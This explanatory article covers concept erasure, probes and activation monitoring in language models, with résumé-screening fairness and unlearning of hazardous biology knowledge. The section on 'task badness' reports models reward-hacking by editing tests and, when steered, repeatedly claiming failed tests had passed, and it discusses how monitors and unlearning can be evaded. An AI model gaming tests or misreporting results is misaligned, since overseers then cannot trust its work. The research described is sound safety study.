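# Erasing or monitoring sensitive concepts inside AI models

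## How a model holds a sensitive concept, and what can be done about it

Concept erasure and activation monitoring are two ways to handle information inside an AI model that its makers do not want it to act on. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, convert text into long lists of numbers and compute their answers from those lists. The numbers can encode an applicant's gender, knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon, or a pattern that tends to appear before the model cheats on a task. Erasure removes such a concept from the model, while monitoring leaves it in place and reads it as the model runs.

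Suppose a company has a language model read résumés and answer yes or no on whether to interview each applicant. Nobody asks the model to consider gender, but a résumé includes a first name, and perhaps a women's rowing club, and the model computes different numbers for Mary than for John. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested several commercial and open models on this task, using real information technology résumés and varying the names to signal race and gender.

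### Activations and concept directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. It then passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates the numbers based on the surrounding text. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations, also called its representation of the input. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. The list for the last token of a résumé reflects all the text before it.

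It would be convenient if one of the 4,096 numbers stood for gender. Usually none does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of AI models, explain that a single unit often responds to several concepts that have nothing to do with each other. Researchers therefore look for directions. They treat the list as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, average the points for women's résumés, average the points for men's, and subtract one average from the other:

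gender direction = average activations (women) − average activations (men)

The result is an arrow pointing from the typical man's résumé to the typical woman's. To see where a new résumé falls along it, we multiply each of its activations by the matching number in the arrow and add up the products. Karvonen and Marks found their race and gender directions in essentially this way, with some rescaling.

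The method assumes that a concept lies along a straight line, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues think the evidence supports a weak version of this hypothesis, in which some concepts lie along straight lines. Others lie along curves or spread over several interacting parts of the space. Even when a direction works well, it may be only one of several places where the model holds the concept, so removing that direction may not delete the concept.

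### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes four steps to build:

1. Collect résumés from applicants whose gender is known, and label each one 1 for a woman and 0 for a man.
2. Run every résumé through the screening model and save the activations at one layer, either those of the last token or the average over all tokens.
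3. Give each of the 4,096 numbers a weight. Multiply each number by its weight, add up the results, and squeeze the total into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights until women's résumés score near 1 and men's near 0.
4. Set a threshold, normally 0.5, and test the probe on résumés that played no part in the training.

If the probe read three activations instead of 4,096, with values 1.2, 0.4 and −0.6, and its weights were 2, −1 and 0.5, the weighted sum would be 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 1.7. The standard squeezing function turns 1.7 into about 0.85, so the probe would answer "woman". The probe does not change the screening model. Its accuracy has to be compared with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer. If 60% of the test résumés come from men, always guessing "man" is right 60% of the time, so 60% accuracy is no evidence that the probe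 detects gender.

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) followed this recipe for concepts such as ambition and envy. Their ambition set had 11,854 short texts, in pairs that shared a sentence structure but differed in whether ambition was present, so that the probe could not succeed by picking up on style. On Llama-3-8B's raw input numbers, before any layer had processed them, the probes scored close to chance (50%), but they did far better at every later layer. Probes reduced to fewer than 80 weights still had good accuracy, which suggests that the information was already in the activations rather than computed by the probe. The researchers then ran the ambition probe through a story word by word. Its output rose above 0.5 when the text turned to someone's ambitions and fell again afterwards, which is the kind of running reading a monitor needs.

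### From word vectors to erasure

Researchers found the gender direction before today's chatbots existed. In 2016 many language programs relied on word embeddings, which give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a popular set with 300 numbers per word, trained on Google News articles. They took ten pairs such as she–he and mother–father, subtracted within each pair, and found that one direction accounted for most of the variation among the differences. Then they placed occupations along the line from "she" to "he". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protege were at the "he" end.

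Their remedy was to subtract. For a word that ought to be neutral, they removed the part of its vector that lay along the gender direction and rescaled what was left:

new vector = old vector − (its component along the gender direction)

Words that are gendered by definition, such as "brother", kept their gender. The group already saw that a word's direct link to gender was only part of the problem. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", though none of these words is gendered by definition. By the group's measure, gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball".

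Later researchers generalised the subtraction and named the task concept erasure. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines the aim as transforming a set of representations so that they carry as little information as possible about one concept and as much as possible about everything else. Researchers also moved from fixed word vectors to models that represent a word differently depending on its context. Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, computed a gender direction in BERT, a 2018 language model, and found "engineer" and "captain" on the male side and "lipstick" and "pink" on the female side.

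### Encoded, used and visible in the output

A probe that reads gender from the screener's activations shows that gender is encoded there, but not that the screener relies on it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this difference in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of these models only on sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still told past from present with 78% to 83% accuracy, against a baseline of 50%, and did about as well as on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors the models started with. When models started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense was only 60% to 63%. A résumé screener could likewise inherit gender from its general training on text, before anyone gives it a hiring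 task.

A model uses a concept if changing the concept changes the output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a test for this, which erases the concept and checks whether the output changes. If the screener's yes and no answers shift once gender is erased, it was using gender. The paper's experiments confirmed that a probe can easily read a property that matters little to the model's predictions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen3 14B, a newer Chinese open model. Probes could often read which broader category a word belonged to, but the corresponding directions had only weak control over the words the model predicted. The erasure test is less conclusive when the output doesn't change because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer another way.

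Auditors can check separately whether the concept affects the output, without looking inside the model. They submit pairs of applications that differ only in the name and compare the results. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit with more than 24,000 paired postings per model, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, while models from 2024 onwards either favoured women or showed no gap. However, a model that shows no bias with one prompt may show it with another. Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias in a simple test, but when they added a company description or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured Black and female applicants, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%. The grounds given in the models' written reasoning sounded neutral throughout.

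Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for all of this in one hiring task. They built a direction for expertise from sentences in which a user sounds like an expert or a beginner, then gave three small open models 111 résumés with names that signalled race and gender. Adding the direction to the activations (steering) raised the smallest model's hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%. So the models used the direction, or at least responded to it. Expertise scores also differed between demographic groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly, so a company that looked only at hiring rates would have missed the difference in scores. Perhaps a name moves the score too little to change a yes-or-no answer. The label "expertise" may not fit the direction well, since rejected candidates often scored higher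 on it than accepted ones in Llama-3-8B.

### Three kinds of sensitive concept

In a résumé screener, gender is a protected attribute, a personal characteristic on which the law restricts decisions. Fuentes and Mueller give a workable reason why it should not count: with profession and education held constant, gender should not change a rational assessor's estimate of someone's expertise. As a rule, gender should have no influence on a model's decision, though there are exceptions outside hiring. For example, a model that reads medical records may need a patient's sex.

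Dangerous knowledge is harder to prohibit because it has legitimate users. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) note in *Mark, Don't Erase* that facts which help in developing vaccines also lower the barrier to creating a biological threat. This overlap also appears in a model's activations. When they plotted questions from a hazardous-biology test and an ordinary virology test by those activations, reduced to two dimensions, 43% of the virology questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. Anything that acts on the whole region will affect virologists too. For *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how models refuse biological questions, the central difficulty for safeguards is blocking dangerous information without censoring useful science.

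An internal state linked to misbehaviour is useful as a warning. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing result by cheating, for example by editing the tests that check its code. They had models write 1,774 short stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none of them about cheating. They took the difference in average activations between the two kinds of story as a "task badness" direction. They then gave Qwen3.6-27B coding tasks that no honest solution could pass. Over the ten turns before the model cheated, its activity measured along this direction rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations. In runs without cheating, the rise was 0.2%.

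Subtracting a moderate amount of this direction cut cheating on one task from 97% of runs to 39%. Subtracting twice as much ended the cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model now repeatedly reported that failed tests had passed. A high reading along this direction is also far from proof of cheating. In 73% of the runs without cheating, the reading at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated, and in another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the reading did not distinguish cheating from honest failure.

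### The positions and the points of intervention

Supporters of erasure argue that a model cannot act on a concept that has been removed from its activations, or on knowledge that has been removed from its weights, the numbers set during training. They consider instructions too fragile a substitute. For example, Karvonen and Marks found that anti-bias prompts failed in realistic settings.

Supporters of monitoring reply that removing a concept can damage related knowledge and destroy a useful signal. They prefer to run probes alongside the model while it is in use and respond when a reading is high. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this use back to the probe's origins as a diagnostic tool.

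The middle position keeps the concept in the model and blocks its influence on the decision. The screener could still address a letter to "Ms Jones", but it would make the same decision about interviewing her as it would for Mr Jones.

| Where one intervenes | What one does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leave material out before training | Drop documents on dangerous pathogens |
| Weights | Change the trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge (unlearning) | Train it until it fails questions about such pathogens |
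| Activations | Transform the numbers while the model runs | Subtract the gender direction, or give every applicant the same value along it |
| Decision | Instruct or train the model to answer differently, or correct its answers | Tell the screener to ignore gender |
| Nowhere | Watch with a probe and respond to its reading | Alert a person when "task badness" climbs |

The choice of method depends partly on where the concept comes from. Gender appears in so much ordinary writing that no filter could plausibly keep it out of the training data, and each new résumé introduces it again. Knowledge of pathogens comes from documents that developers can search for. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) screened training text with a blocklist and passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. A state such as "task badness", by contrast,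 arises only while the model is working. Activations can reveal such trouble early. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that they often revealed reward hacking while the text still looked harmless.

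## The case for erasing a concept from a model's representations

### The independence argument

Suppose the résumé screener's activations had exactly the same distribution for women and for men, so that any given list of numbers was as likely to come from a woman's résumé as from a man's. Then no decision rule that sees only those numbers could interview women and men at different rates. Kairouz, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models*, proved this as a theorem, and the reasoning is short. The share of women who get an interview depends on how often women's résumés produce each possible list of activations, and on what the rule does with each list:

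Pr(interview | woman) = sum over all activations a of Pr(interview | a) × Pr(a | woman)

The first factor depends only on the rule, and the second is by assumption the same for men and women, so their interview rates are equal. This condition is called demographic parity. It holds whether the rule is a linear classifier, a large neural network or a human reader, even if the rule's builder wants to discriminate. The formal proof uses the data-processing inequality, the result from information theory that processing a signal cannot add information about its source.

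Erasure appeals to its supporters largely because it makes the developer responsible for fairness. Thousands of companies may build classifiers on one developer's model, and without erasure someone would have to check each classifier. *FARE* (2022) argues that cleaning the representation first prevents discrimination even by users who don't care about fairness or actively want to discriminate. In *Provably Fair Representations* (2017), the developer gives a regulator a guarantee about fairness and gives users a guarantee about how useful the cleaned data remain, without needing to know what the users will predict.

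Exact independence is hard to reach with real data, so Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, limit the gap between groups instead. The user chooses the largest tolerable gap, say 5 percentage points, and an acceptable chance of exceeding it. The method learns a representation and an adversary, a classifier trained to predict the sensitive attribute from that representation. It then measures, on fresh data, how large a gap the adversary can produce. If the upper end of the confidence interval is within the limit, the method releases the representation. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". In tests on three datasets, six earlier methods either broke the limit at least 10% of the time or predicted less accurately. The guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, which a trained one only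 approximates.

The theorem covers only decisions based on the cleaned activations alone. An employer who also sees the applicant's name can still discriminate. Inside a language model, cleaning only the last token's activations does not meet this condition, because later layers also read the activations of every other token in the résumé.

Independence also holds only for a particular group of people. Suppose a representation keeps only years of experience, and women and men in this year's applicant pool have the same spread of experience. If the women in next year's pool have more, a rule that requires five years will select women and men at different rates, even though the representation hasn't changed. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can guarantee demographic parity for every possible distribution of people. A developer therefore has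 to check the guarantee again when the population changes.

A list of random numbers would satisfy the theorem but be useless for hiring, so practical methods also have to preserve the rest of the activations.

### Erasure compared with an instruction

Telling a model to ignore gender leaves gender in its activations and relies on the model to disregard it. This takes much less work than erasure, but in hiring tests models often fail to follow the instruction. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) tried a range of instructions on open models from the Gemma and LLaMA families. Two of them raised Gemma's bias score, by 45% and 70% in university admissions and by 137% and 141% in hiring. The one with the larger increases told the model that discrimination was illegal and unethical. Other wordings appeared to reduce the bias,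 but only because the model accepted so few applicants that it was unusable.

Prompting also fails to reliably reduce gender bias in newer models. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) gave five models Japanese-format résumés with Japanese prompts and found that all five favoured women. Explicitly telling the models to disregard gender did not reduce the bias in any of them. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested asking the models to explain their decisions and, separately, adding a statement in favour of diversity. Neither change reliably reduced bias compared with the original prompt.

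Deleting the name is another easy option, and in the Japanese test it removed nearly the whole effect. It works less well when the rest of the résumé reveals the attribute. Karvonen and Marks found that models inferred race from an applicant's college and then favoured graduates of historically Black institutions. With anti-bias prompts, bias in their realistic settings still reached 7.6%. Editing the activations typically brought it below 2.5%, though this edit sets the concept to a neutral value rather than erasing it.

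The failure of instructions explains why supporters of erasure want a method that doesn't depend on the model following them, but it doesn't show that erasure works.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Full independence would mean that no classifier, even one not yet invented, could predict the concept from the model's representations better than a constant guess. Researchers first tried to approach this with adversarial training, in which the model learns its task while a second network learns to predict the concept from the model's activations. This training proved difficult, and it requires changing the model. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) pursued a weaker goal that can be met on an already trained model. This goal, linear guardedness, requires only that no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess.

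Their method, iterative nullspace projection or INLP, builds on the subtraction that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used on word vectors. Instead of choosing the gender direction by hand from pairs such as she–he, it learns the direction from data:

1. Train a linear probe to predict gender from the activations. Its weights define a direction, w.
2. Remove from every activation list its component along w.
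3. Train a new probe on what is left.
4. Repeat until no new probe beats the majority baseline.

Suppose a résumé has only two activations, (3, 1), and a probe has weights w = (1, 1). The probe's reading is 3 + 1 = 4. To remove the component along w, we divide 4 by the squared length of w, which is 2, and subtract the resulting multiple, 2w. This gives (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). The probe's reading is now 1 − 1 = 0, and the same procedure gives 0 for every other résumé. "Nullspace" is the mathematical name for the set of points where the reading is zero.

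One round is rarely enough because a model can encode gender in several directions. If the first probe relied mostly on names, the second may use another clue, such as a mention of a rowing club. Each round removes one more direction, at right angles to all the earlier ones, so 35 rounds remove 35 dimensions from the activations.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, a standard set of word vectors. Before the edit, a linear classifier could tell male-leaning from female-leaning words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions taken from hand-picked word pairs lowered it only to 80.7%. The edited vectors were still good for other purposes, and they matched human judgements of word similarity better than before.

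The researchers could use INLP in a deep network because the last step of many classifiers is linear. They trained the network as usual, applied INLP to the activations just before that step, and then retrained only the last step. They tried a version of this on 393,423 short online biographies, predicting which of 28 professions each person had. They measured bias as the gap in true positive rates between women and men, such as how much more often the classifier correctly identifies female nurses as nurses than male nurses. With BERT's activations, 300 rounds of INLP cut the average gap from 0.184 to 0.095 and lowered accuracy on professions from 80.9% to 75.2%.

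In the same experiment, the gap in each profession closely followed the share of women in it when the classifiers were unedited, with a correlation of 0.896 for simple word-vector representations. When an earlier group removed all names and pronouns from the biographies, the correlation was still 0.71. INLP reduced it to 0.425 with every name and pronoun left in place.

A concept can be unreadable across a whole dataset but still readable within part of it. Gender, for example, might be unreadable across all the biographies but still readable among those of nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained each probe on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. They also warned that the guarantee depends on the training data resembling the data in use, and that it does not cover nonlinear classifiers.

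### The minimax version: R-LACE

INLP removes whichever direction the current probe happens to use, which may not be the best one to remove. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, asked instead which single projection would do the most damage to every linear probe. They set this up as a game between a probe, with weights θ, and a projection P that deletes a fixed number of directions:

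minimise over θ, maximise over P: total prediction error of the probe θ on the projected activations Px

The probe is trained to minimize its error, while the projection is chosen to maximize it. This game has an exact solution for some kinds of probe, but not for ordinary classifiers. For those, the computer alternates between improving the probe a little with the projection fixed and adjusting the projection to increase the probe's error with the probe fixed. The set of valid projections is awkward to search because each direction must be either deleted or kept, so the researchers allowed partial deletions during the search. This relaxation gives the method its name, Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure, or R-LACE.

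On the biographies, with BERT's activations, it needed one direction where INLP needed about a hundred:

| Edit to BERT's activations | Directions removed | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |

The majority baseline for gender is 53.5%, so both methods reached their target. R-LACE lost far less accuracy in predicting professions. But it did not reduce bias more. The gap in true positive rates fell from 0.145 to 0.109 with R-LACE and to 0.099 with a hundred rounds of INLP. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the link between hiding gender and closing this gap is not clear-cut.

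They also tested adversarial training, an older method. During training, the adversary's accuracy on gender dropped almost to chance, but a new classifier trained afterwards on the same activations identified gender more than 99% of the time. The training had worked against only that one adversary, which is a good reason to want a guarantee that covers a whole class of probes.

### LEACE and its theorem

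R-LACE still has to search for its projection. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the search with a formula. The formula rests on the theorem that activations are linearly guarded for a concept exactly when every class has the same mean activation. For the screener, this means the average list of numbers for women's résumés must equal the average list for men's.

The same condition can take the form of zero covariance between each activation and the concept, because

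Cov(activation i, class j) = Pr(class j) × (mean of activation i in class j − overall mean of activation i)

The right-hand side is zero for every class only when all the class means coincide.

A linear probe's average output for women is its output at the women's mean activation, and likewise for men, so equal means give equal average outputs. The theorem is about a probe's loss, the penalty for wrong or overconfident answers that training tries to reduce. The usual losses are convex, so varying the outputs around their average can never lower the expected loss. So when the means are equal, no linear probe does better than one that gives everybody the same answer. Conversely, if the means differ, a probe that starts from the best constant guess can lower its loss by putting a small weight on the direction in which they differ.

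Many edits would make the means equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is the original list of activations and μ is the overall mean. The matrix W "whitens" the data by rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions and no two activations correlate. P keeps only the part of the whitened data that is linearly related to the concept. W⁺ converts that part back to the original scale, and the formula subtracts it from x.

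With two classes, and a covariance matrix Σ that has an inverse, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

where d is the difference between the two class means. The fraction is a single number, so LEACE moves every point along d and differs from simple deletion only in how far it moves each one.

LEACE changes the activations less than any other edit that multiplies them by a fixed matrix, adds a fixed list of numbers, and achieves linear guardedness, where change is the average squared distance between the old and new activations. This remains true if the distance measure gives some directions more weight than others.

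### A worked example

Suppose the screener has only two activations, and women and men are equally common among the applicants. The class means differ by d = (1, 0), so after subtracting the overall mean, women average (0.5, 0) and men average (−0.5, 0). The overall covariance matrix is

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

Each activation has a variance of 2, and the covariance between them is 1, so applicants with a high first activation also tend to have a high second one. The inverse is

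Σ⁻¹ = ⅓ × [[2, −1], [−1, 2]]

For a centred point (x₁, x₂), the top of the fraction is (2x₁ − x₂)/3 and the bottom is 2/3. The fraction is therefore x₁ − x₂/2. Subtracting that multiple of (1, 0) gives

(x₁, x₂) → (x₂/2, x₂)

The point (3, 2) becomes (1, 2). Deleting the first activation outright would give (0, 2).

Both edits remove the difference between the class means. LEACE sends both the women's mean (0.5, 0) and the men's mean (−0.5, 0) to (0, 0), because the second coordinate of each is 0. After either edit, no linear probe can do better than a constant guess.

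Deleting the first activation removes more than gender, because that activation also reflects whatever it shares with the second, perhaps experience. The second activation has the same mean for women and men, so LEACE can safely use it to replace x₁ with x₂/2, the best linear estimate of x₁ from x₂. Averaged over all applicants, the squared change under LEACE is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, compared with 2 for deletion.

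*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) introduced Mean Projection, which deletes the direction of the difference in means. On word vectors, one projection hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed words' neighbours less. The LEACE theorem explains why a single projection is enough.

The example also shows why INLP needs so many rounds. The best least-squares probe here points along (2, −1) rather than (1, 0), because it uses the second activation to cancel ordinary variation in the first. Removing the direction (2, −1) moves the women's mean to (0.1, 0.2) and the men's to (−0.1, −0.2). The means still differ, so a new probe can find gender. A second round would remove the only remaining direction, leaving nothing of either activation.

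### How much the linear guarantee delivers

Equal means are much weaker than the full independence in the opening argument. They ensure that any linear score has the same average for women and men, but an interview decision usually depends on whether the score passes a threshold. Suppose half the men score −1 and half score +1, while a quarter of the women score −3 and three quarters score +1. Both groups average 0, but with a threshold of 0, the company interviews 50% of the men and 75% of the women. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the related point that even with equal group means, a linear score can rank members of one group above members of the other more often than chance.

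In the *LEACE* paper's tests on BERT biographies, LEACE was the only one of the three methods to reduce accuracy at predicting gender to chance with a small edit, and it ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gender gap in true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But refitting the profession classifier to the edited activations raised its accuracy to 78.1% and widened the gap to 0.158. This casts doubt on the promise that fairness no longer depends on who builds the classifier. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover gaps within a single profession.

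Choosing the smallest edit has practical value. The researchers applied LEACE to every layer of several language models in order, refitting it each time because an edit at one layer changes what the next layer receives. They erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, the error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. A similar method that also equalises the means, but ignores correlations between activations, raised the error to 3.24, which is worse than guessing from word frequencies alone (2.90). Erasing random directions had no visible effect. However, the smallest edit can still do a lot of damage. In three of four models from another open family, Pythia, even LEACE did worse than the word-frequency guess. Some damage is expected, because a language model needs grammar to predict text.

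LEACE has remained the standard linear method. In *MUtE*, Saillenfest (2026) calls it the state of the art for linear erasure and describes nonlinear erasure as an open challenge. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (November 2026) uses LEACE as its main method for erasing a concept across a whole dataset. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) refines the edit to address the concern that a linear eraser also removes information the task needs. Its method, SPLINCE, still requires equal class means, but also requires the activations' covariance with the task label to stay the same. For a résumé screener, that label could be whether an applicant is qualified.

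### Removing source and language from document embeddings

The clearest recent success for linear erasure is in searching and sorting documents. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, and software compares two documents by multiplying their lists number by number and adding up the products to get a similarity score. Documents about the same subject should score high, but two documents also score higher just because both are in German or both are tweets.

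In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to remove the unwanted similarity between embeddings of documents that share a language or source. They fitted the eraser to labels for each document's language or source, then compared the edited embeddings with the originals across ten embedding models.

One test used summaries of Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions, which exist in German, French and Italian. Given a summary in one language, the software had to find the same case in another, from a pool that also held thousands of other summaries. A second test paired summaries of US Supreme Court cases from Wikipedia, the legal database LexisNexis and the court archive Oyez. The table gives the share of searches in which the correct document came first, for three sizes of a multilingual model called E5:

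| Documents | Erased concept | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss cases, German and Italian | Language | E5-large | 17.5% | 82.6% |
| Swiss cases, German and French | Language | E5-base | 17.8% | 74.8% |
| US cases, Oyez and Wikipedia | Source | E5-small | 39.8% | 75.2% |
| US cases, LexisNexis and Wikipedia | Source | E5-small | 17.6% | 35.3% |

These are among the largest gains. Models that already did well had little room to improve. On French and Italian cases, for example, the model Nomic-v2 went from 96.8% to 97.9%. Erasure also cannot supply an ability that a model lacks. MiniLM, a small model, found the right Italian summary for a German one in 0.3% of searches before the edit and 2.3% after.

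Erasure also helped with sorting by topic. The researchers mixed congressional bill summaries with newspaper articles and had software divide them into 21 clusters, one for each policy topic in a standard coding scheme. They measured purity, the share of documents that belong to the main topic of their cluster. Erasing the source raised purity in all ten models, including from 0.380 to 0.549 in GIST-small.

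Fan and colleagues tested whether an eraser that improves one task could damage others. They applied erasers fitted to the bills and newspapers or to the US court cases to embeddings of unrelated documents from a public benchmark. Across legal search, news search and judgements of sentence similarity, average performance did not fall. Deleting the direction in which the embeddings vary most, as in the early work on word vectors, gave less consistent gains and clearly damaged performance on the benchmark.

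Erasure worked best where language or source dominated the embeddings. In the German and French court summaries, the direction of greatest variation separated the two languages almost perfectly. Across the paired datasets, erasure tended to help more when each dataset's main direction accounted for a larger share of the variation (correlation 0.79).

This is an easier setting than hiring. Nobody is trying to recover the language of a court summary, and the comparison between documents is a simple sum of products, so a linear edit acts directly on the part that causes the problem. But the eraser needs a label for every document it learns from, and enough examples of each label. When Fan and colleagues tried to erase the source of English news articles from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful of articles each, search did not improve. An earlier group had mixed results when it used LEACE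 to remove information about language from a search that used short queries instead of whole documents.

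## The case for removing dangerous knowledge from a model's weights

### Why monitoring fails once weights are public

A monitor works only while someone keeps it running. A company that runs a model on its own servers can read the activations behind every answer and block dangerous answers. A developer that publishes the weights loses this control, because anyone can download the model and run it without the monitor, and nobody can recall the copies. The defining challenge of open-weight safety, according to *Deep Ignorance*, is that later users can modify the model however they like. The 2025 paper estimated that open models were only six to twelve months behind closed ones in ability, so dangerous knowledge in a closed model may be in a publicly available one within about a year.

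Supporters of removal conclude that a published model is safe only if the dangerous knowledge is absent from its weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a later user cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't meet this standard, because the knowledge remains in the weights.

The case for removal also applies to closed models. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) designed the removal method in *The WMDP Benchmark* mainly for companies that keep their weights private. If the knowledge is gone, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals) cannot extract it. The company can still offer the original model to approved virologists and security researchers. The group was less hopeful about open models, and warned that further training could put hazardous knowledge into a model even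 if its developer had kept that knowledge out of the training data. Much of the later research measures how much further training this takes.

### How the task differs from erasing gender

A model answers a question about a pathogen using knowledge stored in its weights, so removing that knowledge means changing the weights. An applicant's gender, by contrast, reaches a screening model through the résumé, and erasure keeps it out of the model's later computation. A separate step that erases dangerous knowledge from the activations would offer no protection, because anyone with a downloaded copy of the model could switch it off.

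LEACE also needs inputs labelled by group, such as women's and men's résumés. Knowledge of a field consists of thousands of separate facts and doesn't divide inputs into such groups. Researchers therefore test removal by checking that the model gets questions about the field wrong but still answers questions on other subjects correctly.

A model can pass this test even when a probe can still easily detect the topic. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models on text with the medical content removed. Linear probes on these models could distinguish medical words from other words almost as well as probes on an ordinary model. The models knew very little medicine, even though nothing had been erased by the standard of linear guardedness. This is good for safety because a model that recognises a dangerous subject can still learn to refuse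 questions about it.

### Measuring hazardous knowledge

Most of this research uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions from Li and colleagues. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right. The first release had 4,157 questions and cost more than $200,000 to develop. The version that *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes has about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

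A public test of real weapons knowledge would be dangerous, so the experts wrote questions about related knowledge, such as techniques someone would need to learn first. They removed anything they judged sensitive. To check that the remaining questions were a fair substitute, the group tested models on 122 sensitive biology questions it had withheld. The models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

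A low score is fairly good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, but a high score doesn't show that it could help build a weapon, which takes much more than recalling facts. Multiple-choice tests also reward guesswork. *Deep Ignorance* found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology questions. The paper uses two stricter versions of the test. One has 868 questions and leaves out those that other models could answer from the options alone. The other, a "cloze" test of 1,076 questions, never shows the model the options side by side and checks which answer the model gives the highest probability.

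### Disturbing the activations: RMU

Li and colleagues also introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, which retrains a few layers of a finished model so that hazardous text produces useless activations. It needs a "forget" set, which for biology consisted of the research papers behind the test questions, and a "retain" set of ordinary Wikipedia articles. It never sees the questions themselves. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

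forget loss = average over hazardous tokens of ‖new activations − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over harmless tokens of ‖new activations − original activations‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The bars mean distance, u is a random direction chosen once at the start, c sets how far to push along it, and α sets how strongly to protect everything else.

Suppose the layer has only two activations, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so the target for every hazardous token is (6, 8). If a word in a virology paper has activations (1, 2), its squared distance from the target is 5² + 6² = 61, and training reduces this by moving the activations towards (6, 8). If a word in a Wikipedia article also starts at (1, 2), any movement adds to the loss. For example, a shift to (1.5, 2) adds 0.25 × α. Training gradually moves the activations for hazardous text to a meaningless point and leaves those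 for other text alone. The researchers found that large activations in an early layer make it hard for later layers to process the text.

On Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, RMU cut accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The most effective of three older methods reached 43.8% on those biology questions and lowered MMLU to 51.2%. Linear probes on the edited model's activations recovered the hazardous answers only slightly more often than chance.

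### Matching a novice: ELM

RMU sets a target for the model's activations but not for its output, and Zephyr-7B trained with RMU wrote incoherent text when asked about the forgotten subject. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) sets a target for the output instead. Its method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), trains the model to write about the subject as a novice would.

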